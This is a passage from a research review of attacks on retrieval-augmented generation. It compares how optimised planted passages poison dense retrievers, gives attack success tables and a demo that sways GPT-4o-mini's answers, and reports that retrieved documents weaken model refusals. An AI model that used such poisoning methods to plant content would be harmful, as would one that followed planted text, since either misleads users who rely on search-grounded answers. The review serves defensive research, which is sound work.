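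Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the retriever and gave models chosen sets of documents that contained the answer to the harmful question, covered the topic without answering it, or were unrelated. They agree with An and colleagues that a model that behaves safely without retrieval may not do so with it. But they found that documents containing the answer reduced safety by far the most, while the effect of documents merely on the topic varied between models. Models behaved most safely with unrelated documents. These results make it more plausible that the content of the documents is a cause.

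They also distinguish between two kinds of refusal. A model may decline because the request is harmful, or because it cannot find the answer in the passages. Both look safe in a simple test, but in the second case the model may comply as soon as the search returns a passage that contains the answer.

If this view is right, all retrieved text, benign or planted, goes to a model whose refusals may be weaker than its developer measured. Indirect prompt injection suggests a similar weakness in the generator, since the attack does harm only if the generator follows the injected instructions.

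### Control over the collection comes first

Corpus poisoning requires write access, so an operator can prevent it by controlling who adds documents. In the company-fees example, a collection limited to the official page would contain only the correct fees, whichever embedding model and generator were used. Knowing where each passage came from also helps after an attack, because the operator can delete everything from the same source. On this view, provenance (the record of where a text came from and who changed it) and write access matter more than the choice of model.

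The record of where a passage came from has to be kept outside the text. The survey by Tran and colleagues describes an attack that adds signals of authority to planted passages. A model that judges a source by its wording could treat these passages as reliable, but their wording would not change a log of which account uploaded the file.

Government agencies take a similar approach, with advice that an operator could follow with any retriever and any generator. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published its security guide for RAG systems, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, on 17 November 2026. The guide warns that attackers have already used some of the published attacks on the components of these systems. It covers system integrity and the risks of using external sources, including how the system accesses and selects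 them. In May 2026, ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, issued *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which recommends limiting the access rights of such systems and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only four works that deal mainly with protecting the integrity of stored documents, compared with 42 on the corresponding attacks. Two of the four record provenance, one by decentralising the records and access controls and the other by attaching cryptographic proof of the path from the evidence to the answer. The other two trace bad answers back to the passages that caused them. The case that the weakness lies in the collection therefore rests more on general security practice than on experiments with RAG systems.

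Controlling what gets indexed is also harder on the open web than in a company's own files. A web search service can choose which sites to index, but a narrow list would remove much of the reason for searching the web.

### Which views are compatible

Tran and colleagues treat the collection, the retriever and the generator as separate targets. The collection determines what information is available, the retriever determines what the system selects from it, and the generator determines how the answer uses the selection. A weakness in one does not rule out a weakness in another. Planted text must enter the collection, be retrieved and then affect the answer, and the chances of these three steps multiply. If they are 50%, 80% and 25%, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. Halving any one of them lowers the total to 5%, which gives no reason to single out one component as the weakness. It matters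 more which chance a defender can reduce easily, and whether it stays low once attackers respond.

The realism argument is mostly about the chance that adversarial text reaches the prompt. Ben-Tov and Sharif estimate this chance for an attacker who knows the retriever, while Nie and colleagues ask how much of it remains after chunking and reranking. Both can be right, since a retriever that is easy to mislead in isolation can be much harder to exploit as part of a larger system.

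An and colleagues observed unsafe answers with no planted text, so their findings do not fit into the product. They conclude that a safe collection will not prevent unsafe behaviour, which contradicts any claim that controlling the collection is enough. The two sides are partly discussing different harms. Provenance mainly protects a user who asks an honest question and could receive a false answer, whereas An and colleagues study a user who asks for something harmful and gets it.

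### The questions that divide them

**Would better retrievers cure the problem?** *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* found that retrievers built from large language models resist poisoning better than older ones, even when the attacker has the weights. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that adversarial training lowers attack success without making search worse. But the newer retrievers still do worse when a user rewords a question with synonyms, and an attempt to make them more robust by spreading out their vectors brought no consistent gain. The history of image defences suggests that improved retrievers should be tested against attacks designed for them. If such attacks keep succeeding, the fix has to come from elsewhere in the system.

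**Do attacks survive real conditions?** All sides accept that some attacks fail in a full pipeline and that adapted attacks do better. They disagree about how much an attacker must know to adapt an attack. Public embedding models make it fairly easy to learn about the retriever, but the reranker's scores, the chunk size and the contents of a private collection may be much harder to learn. If outsiders can succeed without knowing these, the laboratory results are a reasonable warning. Otherwise, the main danger comes from insiders and from attacks on systems built entirely from public parts.

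An and colleagues say that harmful content isn't needed to weaken refusals, because most of the unsafe answers they saw followed harmless documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found support for this in only some of their models. Filtering out passages that contain harmful answers would prevent much of the damage if those passages are its main cause. But if harmless passages on the same topic are enough to weaken refusals, a filter would have nothing to remove, and developers would have to train refusals on prompts that include retrieved text.

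Responsibility for defence is spread across several organisations. One company may develop the embedding model, another the generator, and a third may operate the service and choose its documents. The operator can add a reranker or restrict uploads today, but usually cannot retrain a commercial generator. The generator's developer can improve its refusals, but cannot control what a customer indexes. Tran and colleagues sort defences by stage because what a system can do about an attack depends on where it can intervene.

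## How far rankings move when the attacker knows the retriever

Four studies measured how high planted passages rank when the attacker has the retriever's weights. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the retriever, the range of questions the passages had to match and how the attacker searched for wording.

### Passages aimed at every question

Zhong and colleagues gave their attacker a large set of training questions and optimised one 50-token passage for each group of similar questions. They then tested the passages on other questions from the same source. The two sources were Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages to search, and MS MARCO, a set of real search queries with 8.8 million passages.

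The table gives the top-20 success rates on unseen Natural Questions queries. The last column comes from Li and colleagues, who reran the original code.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
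| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

A single adversarial passage reached the top 20 for 84% of questions on Contriever. On the last version of DPR, fifty passages did so for only 19% of questions, and for 7% in the rerun. Fifty passages make up about one in 54,000 passages in the collection, and the success rate was still rising at that point on every retriever except Contriever, where it was already close to 100%.

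Results for a single passage can vary a lot between runs, because the search for wording starts from a random text and some starting texts lead to better passages than others. When Li and colleagues ran their faster version of the attack on Contriever five times, one passage succeeded on 73.1% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points. With ten passages, the standard deviation was 0.4 points.

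A rate per question also understates how many users will get a planted passage in their results. The ten passages carrying a conspiracy claim succeeded on 59.6% of questions. If successes are independent across questions, a user who asks three questions has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.404³) of getting the claim in the first 20 results at least once.

Zhong and colleagues also attacked ColBERT, which stores one vector per token instead of one per passage. Fifty passages of the usual length reached the top 20 for 11.5% of Natural Questions queries. Passages five times as long reached it for 20.1%, close to the original figure for DPR. According to the team, ColBERT is harder to attack because changing one token has less effect on a score computed from many vectors.

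The passages also worked in subject areas they had not been optimised for. The team took the fifty passages written for Natural Questions on Contriever and planted them in other collections. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance, 97.2% of questions from the forum Quora and 90.0% of queries about COVID-19 research. The lowest rates were 76.1% on a collection of scientific papers and 69.6% on a collection of debating arguments. These figures are all for Contriever, the easiest target in the study, so they are weak evidence of how well passages would work across subject areas on a harder retriever.

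An attacker targeting Contriever does not need sample questions. Li and colleagues instead optimised the planted text to resemble passages from the searched collection. They planted one passage for every 10,000 in the collection, or about one among the debating arguments and six among the financial documents. On both versions of Contriever, the planted text reached the top 20 for more than 80% of questions in both collections. The attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

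### One question, one topic or everything

Ben-Tov and Sharif also gave the attacker white-box access but set a harder task. Each passage had to open with a fixed message, and it counted as a success only if it ranked in the top ten results. They attacked nine retrievers searching the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and varied how much the attacker knew about the questions.

At the first level, the attacker knows the exact question. The optimised passage always ranked first, as in the earlier comparison of attacks, while the message alone never reached the top ten. One of the 50 questions asked for the name of the horse ridden by Hopalong Cassidy, a fictional cowboy. The retriever E5 gave a score of 0.905 to a passage saying the horse was called Topper, and 0.976 to the planted passage, which opened with an unrelated insult about disabled people.

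At the second level, the attacker knows only the topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics that recur in real searches, including Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and Boston. They gave the attacker half of the searches that mention each topic and tested the passages on the other half. At the third level, the attacker wants its passages to appear for any question and has a random sample of about 25,000 searches. The test used about 7,000 unseen searches on every kind of subject.

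The table shows how often a planted passage reached the first ten results for unseen questions. The topic figures are averages over the eight topics.

| Retriever | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
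| E5 | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

After ten passages were planted among 8.8 million, a planted passage appeared in the first ten results for most unseen questions on the topic with six of the nine retrievers, and for between a quarter and a half of them with the other three. With all nine retrievers, almost every question on the topic had a planted passage in its first 100 results. Planted text would therefore reach the reranker in systems that pass it a long shortlist.

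The success rate on E5 fell from 70.4% to 9.5% when the attack targeted queries on any subject rather than on one topic, even though the attacker could plant 100 passages instead of 10. A hundred passages are still too few to be close in embedding space to everything people search for.

The topic results would mean less if the test questions were near-copies of the ones the attacker had seen. Ben-Tov and Sharif found few such close matches, mostly from popular searches. When they repeated the test on the 30% of questions least like any the attacker had seen, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages. Popular searches therefore explain some of the success, but not most of it.

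The attacker also does not need a log of real searches. In another test, the attacker instead used about 250 questions on each topic written by a language model. The resulting passages sometimes did as well as those based on real searches and sometimes did worse, depending on how closely the invented questions resembled what people ask.

Results for the any-subject attack also vary between datasets. When Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the attack on Natural Questions, the rate was higher than on MS MARCO, rising from 9.5% to 45.4% on E5 and from 12.9% to 41.3% on ANCE.

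### A test with strong competitors

On commercial subjects, a planted passage has to outrank text that companies wrote to be found in searches. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with an invented phone brand. They had a language model write 150 questions that a buyer might ask, and let the attacker use half of them. They then added 200 passages promoting real brands to the MS MARCO collection, including direct answers to such questions, and attacked E5.

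Ten copies of a plain advertisement for the invented phone never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised versions reached them for 76.2% of the unseen questions. Before the attack, the iPhone appeared for a similar share, 77.5%, with about 115,000 passages in the collection containing one of its keywords. The advertisement was a joke that listed deleting important photos and setting alarms for three in the morning as selling points, so its content did not justify ranking it above the other passages.

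The real brands' rates changed little. The iPhone's fell to 75.0% and the Google Pixel's fell from 68.8% to 65.0%, while the Samsung Galaxy's stayed at 82.5%. A person reading a page of ten results would still find these phones. A language model that reads only the first three results could miss some of them, but the test did not measure that.

### Retrievers built from large language models

The retrievers in the main tests by Zhong and colleagues and by Ben-Tov and Sharif are small by current standards, and most have around 110 million parameters. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, from April 2026, tested eight retrievers, six of them built from language models with four to eight billion parameters. Its design follows that of Zhong and colleagues. The attacker optimises 50-token passages for groups of training questions on every subject, and succeeds when a passage reaches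 the first 20 results for an unseen question. The team used Li and colleagues' faster version of HotFlip and ran each test five times.

These are the average success rates with fifty planted passages. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require combining two Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
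| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two retrievers are of the older, smaller type, and the other six are built from large language models. As a group, the newer models resisted this attack much better than Contriever, but they differ widely. Against Linq, the attack almost never succeeded on MS MARCO but succeeded on nearly half the questions in HotpotQA. Training a retriever for difficult reasoning does not reliably protect it. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed were all designed for such reasoning, but only ReasonIR stayed below 4% on every dataset.

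Within the Qwen3 family, larger retrievers were generally harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of questions against the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and on 11.0% against the largest, with eight billion. On Natural Questions, however, the middle-sized model resisted slightly better than the largest. Retrievers could resist the attack and still search well, as GTE and Qwen3 were also among the best in the study at finding relevant passages.

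### Why the two recent studies seem to disagree

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried their attack on three newer retrievers. Ten passages on one topic reached the first ten results for 53.5% of unseen questions on GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% on a Qwen3 retriever and 20.3% on Stella. The researchers judged the first two about as easy to attack as the average older model. In the 2026 study, fifty passages aimed at a Qwen3 retriever reached the first 20 results for only 0.3% of MS MARCO questions, although both teams searched the same collection and had full access to the weights.

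Much of the gap comes from the breadth of the questions. The 43.0% is for questions on a single topic, whereas the 0.3% is for questions on every subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif found the same contrast on MiniLM, where their attack succeeded on 37.9% of questions on a chosen topic but only 0.9% of questions on any subject. That 0.9% would look excellent in the 2026 table, so a very low attack success rate on broad questions doesn't rule out a serious weakness on narrow ones.

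The two teams also used different methods to search for wording. The 2026 study used a descendant of the attack by Zhong and colleagues, while Ben-Tov and Sharif had designed a stronger one and ran both attacks on E5. With 100 passages and questions on any subject, the older attack got a passage into the top ten results for 1.4% of questions and the newer one for 9.5%. With a single passage on one topic, the rates were 17.4% and 42.6%.

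Retrievers that share a name also differ between the studies. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked the Qwen3 retriever with 0.6 billion parameters, while the 0.3% figure is for the version with eight billion. "GTE" is a family of retrievers from one developer. GTE-ModernBERT is a compact model, while the GTE in the 2026 study has seven billion parameters and is based on the language model Qwen2. Stella is also based on Qwen2 and was the most resistant of Ben-Tov and Sharif's three additions, though they expect an attack adapted to larger models would do better against it.

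Model size alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 43.0% to 0.3%, since going from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model only roughly halved the success rate on HotpotQA. Narrowing the questions from any subject to one topic raised the rate on E5 sevenfold, even with a tenth as many passages, and the better search for wording raised it almost sevenfold on broad questions. Nobody has varied model size, question breadth and search method on the same retriever, so how much each contributes is unknown.

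Other differences, however, made success easier in the 2026 study, which counted the first 20 results instead of the first ten and did not require its passages to carry a message. The effect can be large. On the version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, the older type of attack succeeded on 89.3% of MS MARCO questions in the 2026 study but only 2.3% in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, although they planted twice as many passages. The mismatch between tokens and text also held the older attack back in their tests. It is therefore much safer to compare retrievers within one study than to compare figures across the two.

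### What a result of 0% can show

The team recorded a 0% success rate against GTE on all three datasets, over too many questions for luck to explain. Natural Questions alone supplied 3,452. If the planted passages had a true success rate of even 0.1%, each run would produce three or four successes on average, and five runs about 17. An attacker who reruns this published method against GTE, with up to fifty passages and no particular topic, should expect to fail.

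A better attack might still succeed, as it did on GTR-T5. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the older attack on that retriever with 100 passages and questions on any subject. None of the passages reached the first ten results, and they reached the first 100 for only 0.04% of questions. With the stronger attack, passages reached the first ten for 3.4% of the same questions and the first 100 for 27.3%, so the older attack had missed the first ten because of its own limits.

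*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* describes full access to the model, with no defences in place, as the worst-case upper bound on the attack's effectiveness. This is the upper limit of an attacker's access but not of their skill, because two people with the same weights can find passages of very different quality.

Researchers can find out which of the two is holding a result down. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated their test with ideal vectors for an attack with 100 passages on any subject. The success rate of these vectors serves as an approximate ceiling for text aimed at the same targets:

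| Retriever | Optimised text | Ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| GTR-T5 | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | 0.9% | 1.3% |

On Arctic, the text succeeded less than a quarter as often as the vectors it was meant to match. Most of Arctic's apparent resistance comes from the difficulty of finding words that produce the right vector, and a better search could remove it. On MiniLM, even text that matched the vector perfectly would have succeeded on only about 1.3% of questions, so the low rate reflects the retriever itself. The 0.9% on MiniLM is therefore better evidence of resistance to broad attacks than a 0% reported without such an upper limit.

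The ceiling is approximate because it depends on the number of passages and on how the attacker groups the questions, and a different choice of targets might exceed it. It also applies to one range of questions, and MiniLM did much worse on single topics. Still, the same check on GTE would show whether its zeros come from the arrangement of its vectors or from a search that got stuck. The cause is still unknown, partly because GTE's developers have not published the details of its training.

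The zeros also don't cover attackers who know the question in advance. On the small Qwen3 retriever, Ben-Tov and Sharif added the question after their message, without any optimisation, and the passage reached the top ten results for all 50 questions. GTE probably has some weakness of this kind too, since a search model that gave low scores to text repeating the question would struggle to find relevant passages.

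### From retrieved text to changed answers

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the effect on a language model's answers as well as on rankings. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter novels to the chat application OpenWebUI and kept its default settings. The application searched the novels with MiniLM and gave the three top-ranked passages to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The attacker wanted the answers to portray Harry Potter negatively, so the planted message called him a self-absorbed hero who does not deserve his fame. The researchers reused the ten passages they had optimised for Harry Potter searches in MS MARCO, without adapting them to the novels or the new questions, and inserted them at random points in the first book. The application then cut the books into chunks by its own rules, so planted text often ended up in the same chunk as part of the story.

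The researchers used GPT-4 to write 20 questions about how the books portray Harry Potter, such as whether he is egotistical, and to judge whether each answer was negative towards him. They checked these judgments by hand. They compared the original novels, the novels with the plain message added and the novels with the optimised passages.

| Collection | Planted text retrieved | Negative answers |
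|---|---|---|
| Original novels | not applicable | 0% |
| Plain message added | 5% | 0% |
| Optimised passages added | 65% | 35% |

In whole numbers, the search retrieved the plain message for one question and the optimised passages for 13. Seven answers turned negative. If all seven came from the 13 questions for which the model had read planted text, the text changed the answer in 54% of the cases in which it had the chance:

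0.65 × 0.54 = 0.35

Optimisation mainly affected the first factor, whether the message reached the prompt. The message was the same in both versions, but the optimised wording got it into the prompt 13 times instead of once. There it competed with the other search results, and in the remaining six cases it apparently did not persuade the model.

An answer could be judged negative even if the model had not adopted the attacker's opinion. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini repeated the insult almost word for word, but attributed it to its context and added that readers' opinions of the character vary. The judge reasonably counted this as negative, since the user had asked about the books and got the attacker's view of them. But the effect is milder than if the model had flatly stated that Harry Potter is egotistic.

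The test has only 20 questions, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 43% to 82% for the retrieval rate and from about 18% to 57% for the share of negative answers. Questions about whether a hero is egotistic also invite opinions, and a model may be easier to sway on these than on a fact such as the name of his school. The test also used only one older generator, so its results don't show how current models would weigh the same three passages.

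The retrieval result is surprisingly high for MiniLM, one of the more resistant models in the main experiments. In those experiments, ten planted passages reached the first ten results for 37.9% of topic questions on average, while here they reached the first three for 65%. One likely reason is that they had less competition. Seven novels contain far fewer passages than MS MARCO's 8.8 million, and a novel mostly shows its hero in action, so few of its passages describe his character in general terms. Many company collections are also small, and a planted passage on a subject that the company's own documents barely cover would face just as little competition.

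## Why some retrievers are easier to mislead than others

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack used 100 passages to target questions on any subject. It succeeded on 93.6% of questions against Contriever but only 0.5% against the cosine version of MPNet. Both models have about 110 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so size does not explain the gap. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the geometry of the embeddings: how long the vectors are, how close together they are, and whether some lie close to unusually many others.

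### Long vectors

The dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on the angle θ between them:

q · p = ‖q‖ × ‖p‖ × cos θ

For any one question, ‖q‖ is the same whichever passage the retriever scores. Only the passage's length and angle can therefore change the ranking, as Feng and Watanabe (2026) prove in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*. Suppose the question has the vector (1, 0) and the collection holds two passages:

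| Passage vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second passage's vector is at a 37° angle to the question's, compared with 53° for the first. The dot product still ranks the first passage higher because its vector is five times as long, while cosine similarity ranks the second higher. To get a dot product above 0.8, a vector of length 5 has to be within about 81° of the question's vector, while a vector of length 1 has to be within 37°. An attacker who can lengthen a passage's vector can therefore make it score highly for more questions without changing its direction.

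The attacker can't set a vector's length directly and has to find wording that the encoder turns into a long vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack did this very well on the version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO. For the question about Hopalong Cassidy's horse, their planted passage scored 4.29, while the best genuine passage scored 1.97 and the question scored 2.36 against itself. These scores imply that the planted passage's vector was at least 1.8 times as long as the question's. With cosine similarity, no passage could score higher than the question does against itself, because that score is already the maximum of 1.

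The attack raised scores less on other dot-product models. On ANCE, an unrelated message scored 698 on average and an optimised passage 719, an increase of only 3%. ANCE ends with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and probably keeps the lengths nearly constant. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the attack did better on models where the planted vectors were longer, but they do not explain why some models allow such long vectors.

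They also report that dot-product models were more vulnerable as a group. With ten passages on one topic, the attack's success rate averaged 79% across the four dot-product models and 52% across the five cosine models. Most of that gap comes from the two versions of Contriever. Without them, the dot-product average is 58%, and two cosine models, Arctic and E5, were easier to attack than either of the remaining dot-product models. In a fairer comparison, between the two versions of MPNet, the attack succeeded about twice as often on the dot-product version, although that version also combines its token vectors differently.

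Switching to cosine would remove the advantage of long vectors, but length can be useful in ordinary search. Feng and Watanabe trained the same encoders several times and changed only how the score treats length. On BEIR, a standard collection of search tests scored from 0 to 100, Contriever reached 41.0 with cosine and 43.5 with the dot product. A third version, which ignored the passage's length but kept the question's length during training, reached 42.5. It therefore kept more than half of the dot product's advantage over cosine on BEIR, and it kept slightly less than half on BRIGHT, a test that requires more reasoning. At search time this version ranks passages by angle alone, as cosine does, so an attacker would gain nothing from a long vector. Feng and Watanabe did not attack any of these models, so the effect on security is untested.

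### Crowded directions

Embeddings are anisotropic when they cluster in a narrow cone instead of pointing evenly in all directions. The usual measure is the average cosine between randomly chosen texts. If the directions were evenly spread, this average would be close to zero, and a typical pair of 768-dimensional vectors would have a cosine about 0.04 (1/√768) above or below zero. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared offensive statements with 50 randomly chosen search queries, the average cosine was 0.02 on MiniLM and 0.69 on E5.

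Crowding makes the mean direction of a set of questions a better target. If n questions have vectors of length 1, and the average cosine between two different questions is ρ, then their average cosine with the mean direction is

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For 100 questions, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 raises this cosine from 0.10 to 0.71.

However, genuine passages also score higher in a crowded space, so the planted passage has more to beat. A simplified model shows which effect is larger. Suppose every vector has length 1 and consists of a part that all texts share and a part of its own. In a crowded space, the shared part has length 0.8, and in a spread-out space it has length 0.2. A "fair match" is a genuine passage whose own part has a cosine of 0.4 with the question's own part, and for a "close match" that cosine is 0.7. The planted passage points in the shared direction only. These are the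 cosines with the question:

| Passage | Spread-out space | Crowded space |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Fair match | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Close match | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Planted passage | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the crowded space, the planted passage ranks above every fair match for any question, but below a close match. In the spread-out space, it ranks below both kinds of match. If real embeddings behave like this, crowding helps an attacker most on questions that the collection answers poorly.

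Ben-Tov and Sharif found that cosine models with more crowded embeddings were generally easier to attack, and that E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM. Attacks using ideal vectors, which skip the search for wording, also succeeded far more often on E5, so most of the difference must come from how the two models arrange their vectors. MiniLM also has half as many layers as E5 and vectors half the size, so crowding may not be the only relevant difference. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link between crowding and vulnerability as a hypothesis and leave its cause to future work.

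### Hubs

A hub is a point that is a near neighbour of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured hubness by counting, for each point, how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, so if some points appear on many lists, others must appear on few or none. With five points and k = 1, the counts might be 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. If one point is the nearest neighbour of all the others, they are 4, 1, 0, 0, 0. Skewness measures how lopsided the counts are:

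skewness = average of (count − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

It is 0 for the first set of counts and about 1.3 for the second. In retrieval, the equivalent count is the number of queries for which a passage reaches the top k results.

Hubs tend to become more pronounced as the number of dimensions grows. For 10,000 random points spread uniformly through a cube, skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 5.4 in 100. Radovanović and colleagues found the same tendency in 50 real datasets, with a correlation of 0.62 between dimensions and skewness. But hubs did not form when the points followed a normal distribution, which spreads their directions evenly, and were compared by cosine. They expect such data to be rare in practice, but the exception suggests that having many dimensions does not by itself create hubs in a cosine-based search.

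Ordinary hubs are also much weaker than planted ones. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) examined the 1% of documents that a search of 100,000 financial and scientific texts returned most often. A typical one appeared in the top ten results for only about six of 5,571 test points, most of them real queries. By contrast, they counted a planted hub as effective only if the search returned it for at least 20% of queries on its target topic. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary and altered images.

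Pathak and Sharma link hubs to crowding. They compared the mean direction of each topic's queries with the mean direction of all queries, and the average cosine ranged from 0.47 to 0.96 across five encoders. They then searched for a vector that ranked high on one topic but rarely appeared on others, and found none. In a crowded space, moving a vector towards one topic's questions also moves it towards those of other topics. A planted passage can still do far better on its own topic than elsewhere. Pathak and Sharma say their results are consistent with this explanation, but don't claim that crowding is the only cause.

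Hubness is the least satisfying of the proposed causes because a planted passage that ranks high for many questions is a hub by definition. Hubness could explain why some retrievers are weaker than others only if the hubness of a retriever's ordinary passages predicted how well attacks on it succeed. Neither Ben-Tov and Sharif nor Pathak and Sharma report testing this across retrievers.

### Seven retrievers compared

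*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* looked for properties that predict how well a retriever resists poisoning and how well its search quality holds up when a user misspells a word, swaps two words, uses a synonym, paraphrases the question or leaves out small words such as "the". These problems differ because changing the question's wording moves its vector, while poisoning adds a new passage. The paper excluded Contriever from the comparison because long vectors distort its scores. The remaining seven retrievers all use cosine similarity.

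The team measured crowding by the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passages. It also used the score from *IsoScore* (2021), which is roughly the fraction of dimensions that the embeddings use evenly. The two measures can disagree. For example, vectors spread evenly around a circle in a 768-dimensional space have an average cosine of zero, which indicates no crowding, but their IsoScore is also close to zero because they use only two dimensions. The third property was the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector. A model that stretches vectors less might react less to small changes in its input. Finally, the team compared three sizes of the Qwen3 retriever.

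In the table, r is the correlation, and ranges cover the three datasets (Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA).

| Property | Poisoning | Reworded queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | r = 0.91 on MS MARCO, no significant link on the other two | r = 0.75 to 0.92 for misspellings, 0.71 to 0.97 for synonyms |
| IsoScore | r = 0.14 to 0.65, none significant | Weak links in varying directions |
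| Spectral norm | r = −0.04 to 0.39, none significant | No significant links |
| Larger Qwen3 model | Mostly harder to poison | Mostly more stable, especially for misspellings and synonyms |

Average cosine therefore predicts trouble with misspellings and synonyms fairly well, but it predicts vulnerability to poisoning much less reliably. Even the 0.91 correlation on MS MARCO mostly reflects a difference between two small groups of retrievers. With fifty planted passages, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of questions for four of the retrievers and on 6% to 10% for the other three.

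Retrievers that used their embedding dimensions more evenly, as measured by IsoScore, tended to be slightly easier to poison, which if anything is evidence against the idea that even embeddings are safer. Size had a clearer effect within the Qwen3 family. On Natural Questions, misspellings cut search quality by 17.4% for the smallest model and 10.1% for the largest, but size helped less with swapped words and paraphrases. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a general rule.

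### Why these correlations do not establish a cause

With only seven retrievers, chance can strongly affect the correlations. A correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.99, and one below about 0.75 is not significant at the usual 5% level. The team also tested three properties against six outcomes on three datasets, which makes 54 correlations. Even if none of the properties mattered, we would expect two or three of these to be significant by chance. The links with misspellings and synonyms are more credible because they recur across datasets.

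Testing more retrievers would reduce the role of chance, but they would still differ in many ways at once, including training data, size and the language model they started from. Training on more varied data, for example, might both spread the vectors better and improve resistance to attack, without either effect causing the other. The two versions of Contriever both use the dot product and have the same architecture, but further training on MS MARCO cut the success of Ben-Tov and Sharif's any-subject attack by about two fifths.

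### Changing the geometry on purpose

Testing whether a property causes robustness requires changing it and measuring the effect. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* did this twice with the smallest Qwen3 model. The first experiment added a penalty during training whenever the embeddings of different documents were too similar. On a set of financial questions, this reduced average cosine similarity from 0.801 to 0.139, while search quality stayed at 35.5 out of 100. But the retrained model was not consistently better at handling reworded queries.

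This result deserves more weight than the correlations. Average cosine had been the best predictor of trouble with reworded queries, but changing it greatly brought no reliable improvement. The team concluded that average cosine is more useful for diagnosing a weak model than as a training goal.

The second experiment changed the attention pattern, which determines which other words the model can use when it processes each word. Qwen3 normally uses only earlier words. GTE, the retriever on which the poisoning attack never succeeded, also uses later ones, so the team converted Qwen3 to do the same. Again, robustness did not consistently improve. The team notes that such a conversion may need far more training than it received, so attention may still matter.

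Neither experiment settles the question for poisoning, because the team tested the first model only on reworded queries and published no poisoning rates for either model. Ben-Tov and Sharif's suggestion that training for more evenly spread embeddings might deter attacks therefore remains untested. The quickest test would be to run the same strong attack on the Qwen3 model with and without the penalty. Ben-Tov and Sharif have already shown that the standard version is vulnerable to attacks on a single topic.

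### An experiment that could settle it

A fuller experiment would test whether the weakness comes from embedding search itself or from how developers currently train retrievers. Researchers would start from one pretrained model and one set of training data, then train versions that differ in a single property, such as the scoring rule, the penalty on crowding or the number of dimensions. They would train each version with several random seeds and compare only versions that search about equally well. They would then design an attack for each version and test it against queries on one topic and against queries on any subject. Testing ideal vectors as well would show whether a low success rate came from the geometry or from a poor search for wording. Feng and Watanabe have already trained suitable models for testing vector length, so that part would need only the attacks.

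If changing one property made both the adversarial text and the ideal vectors much less successful without hurting search quality, the weakness would come from current training. If ideal vectors still reached the top results in every version, the weakness would more likely come from embedding search itself.

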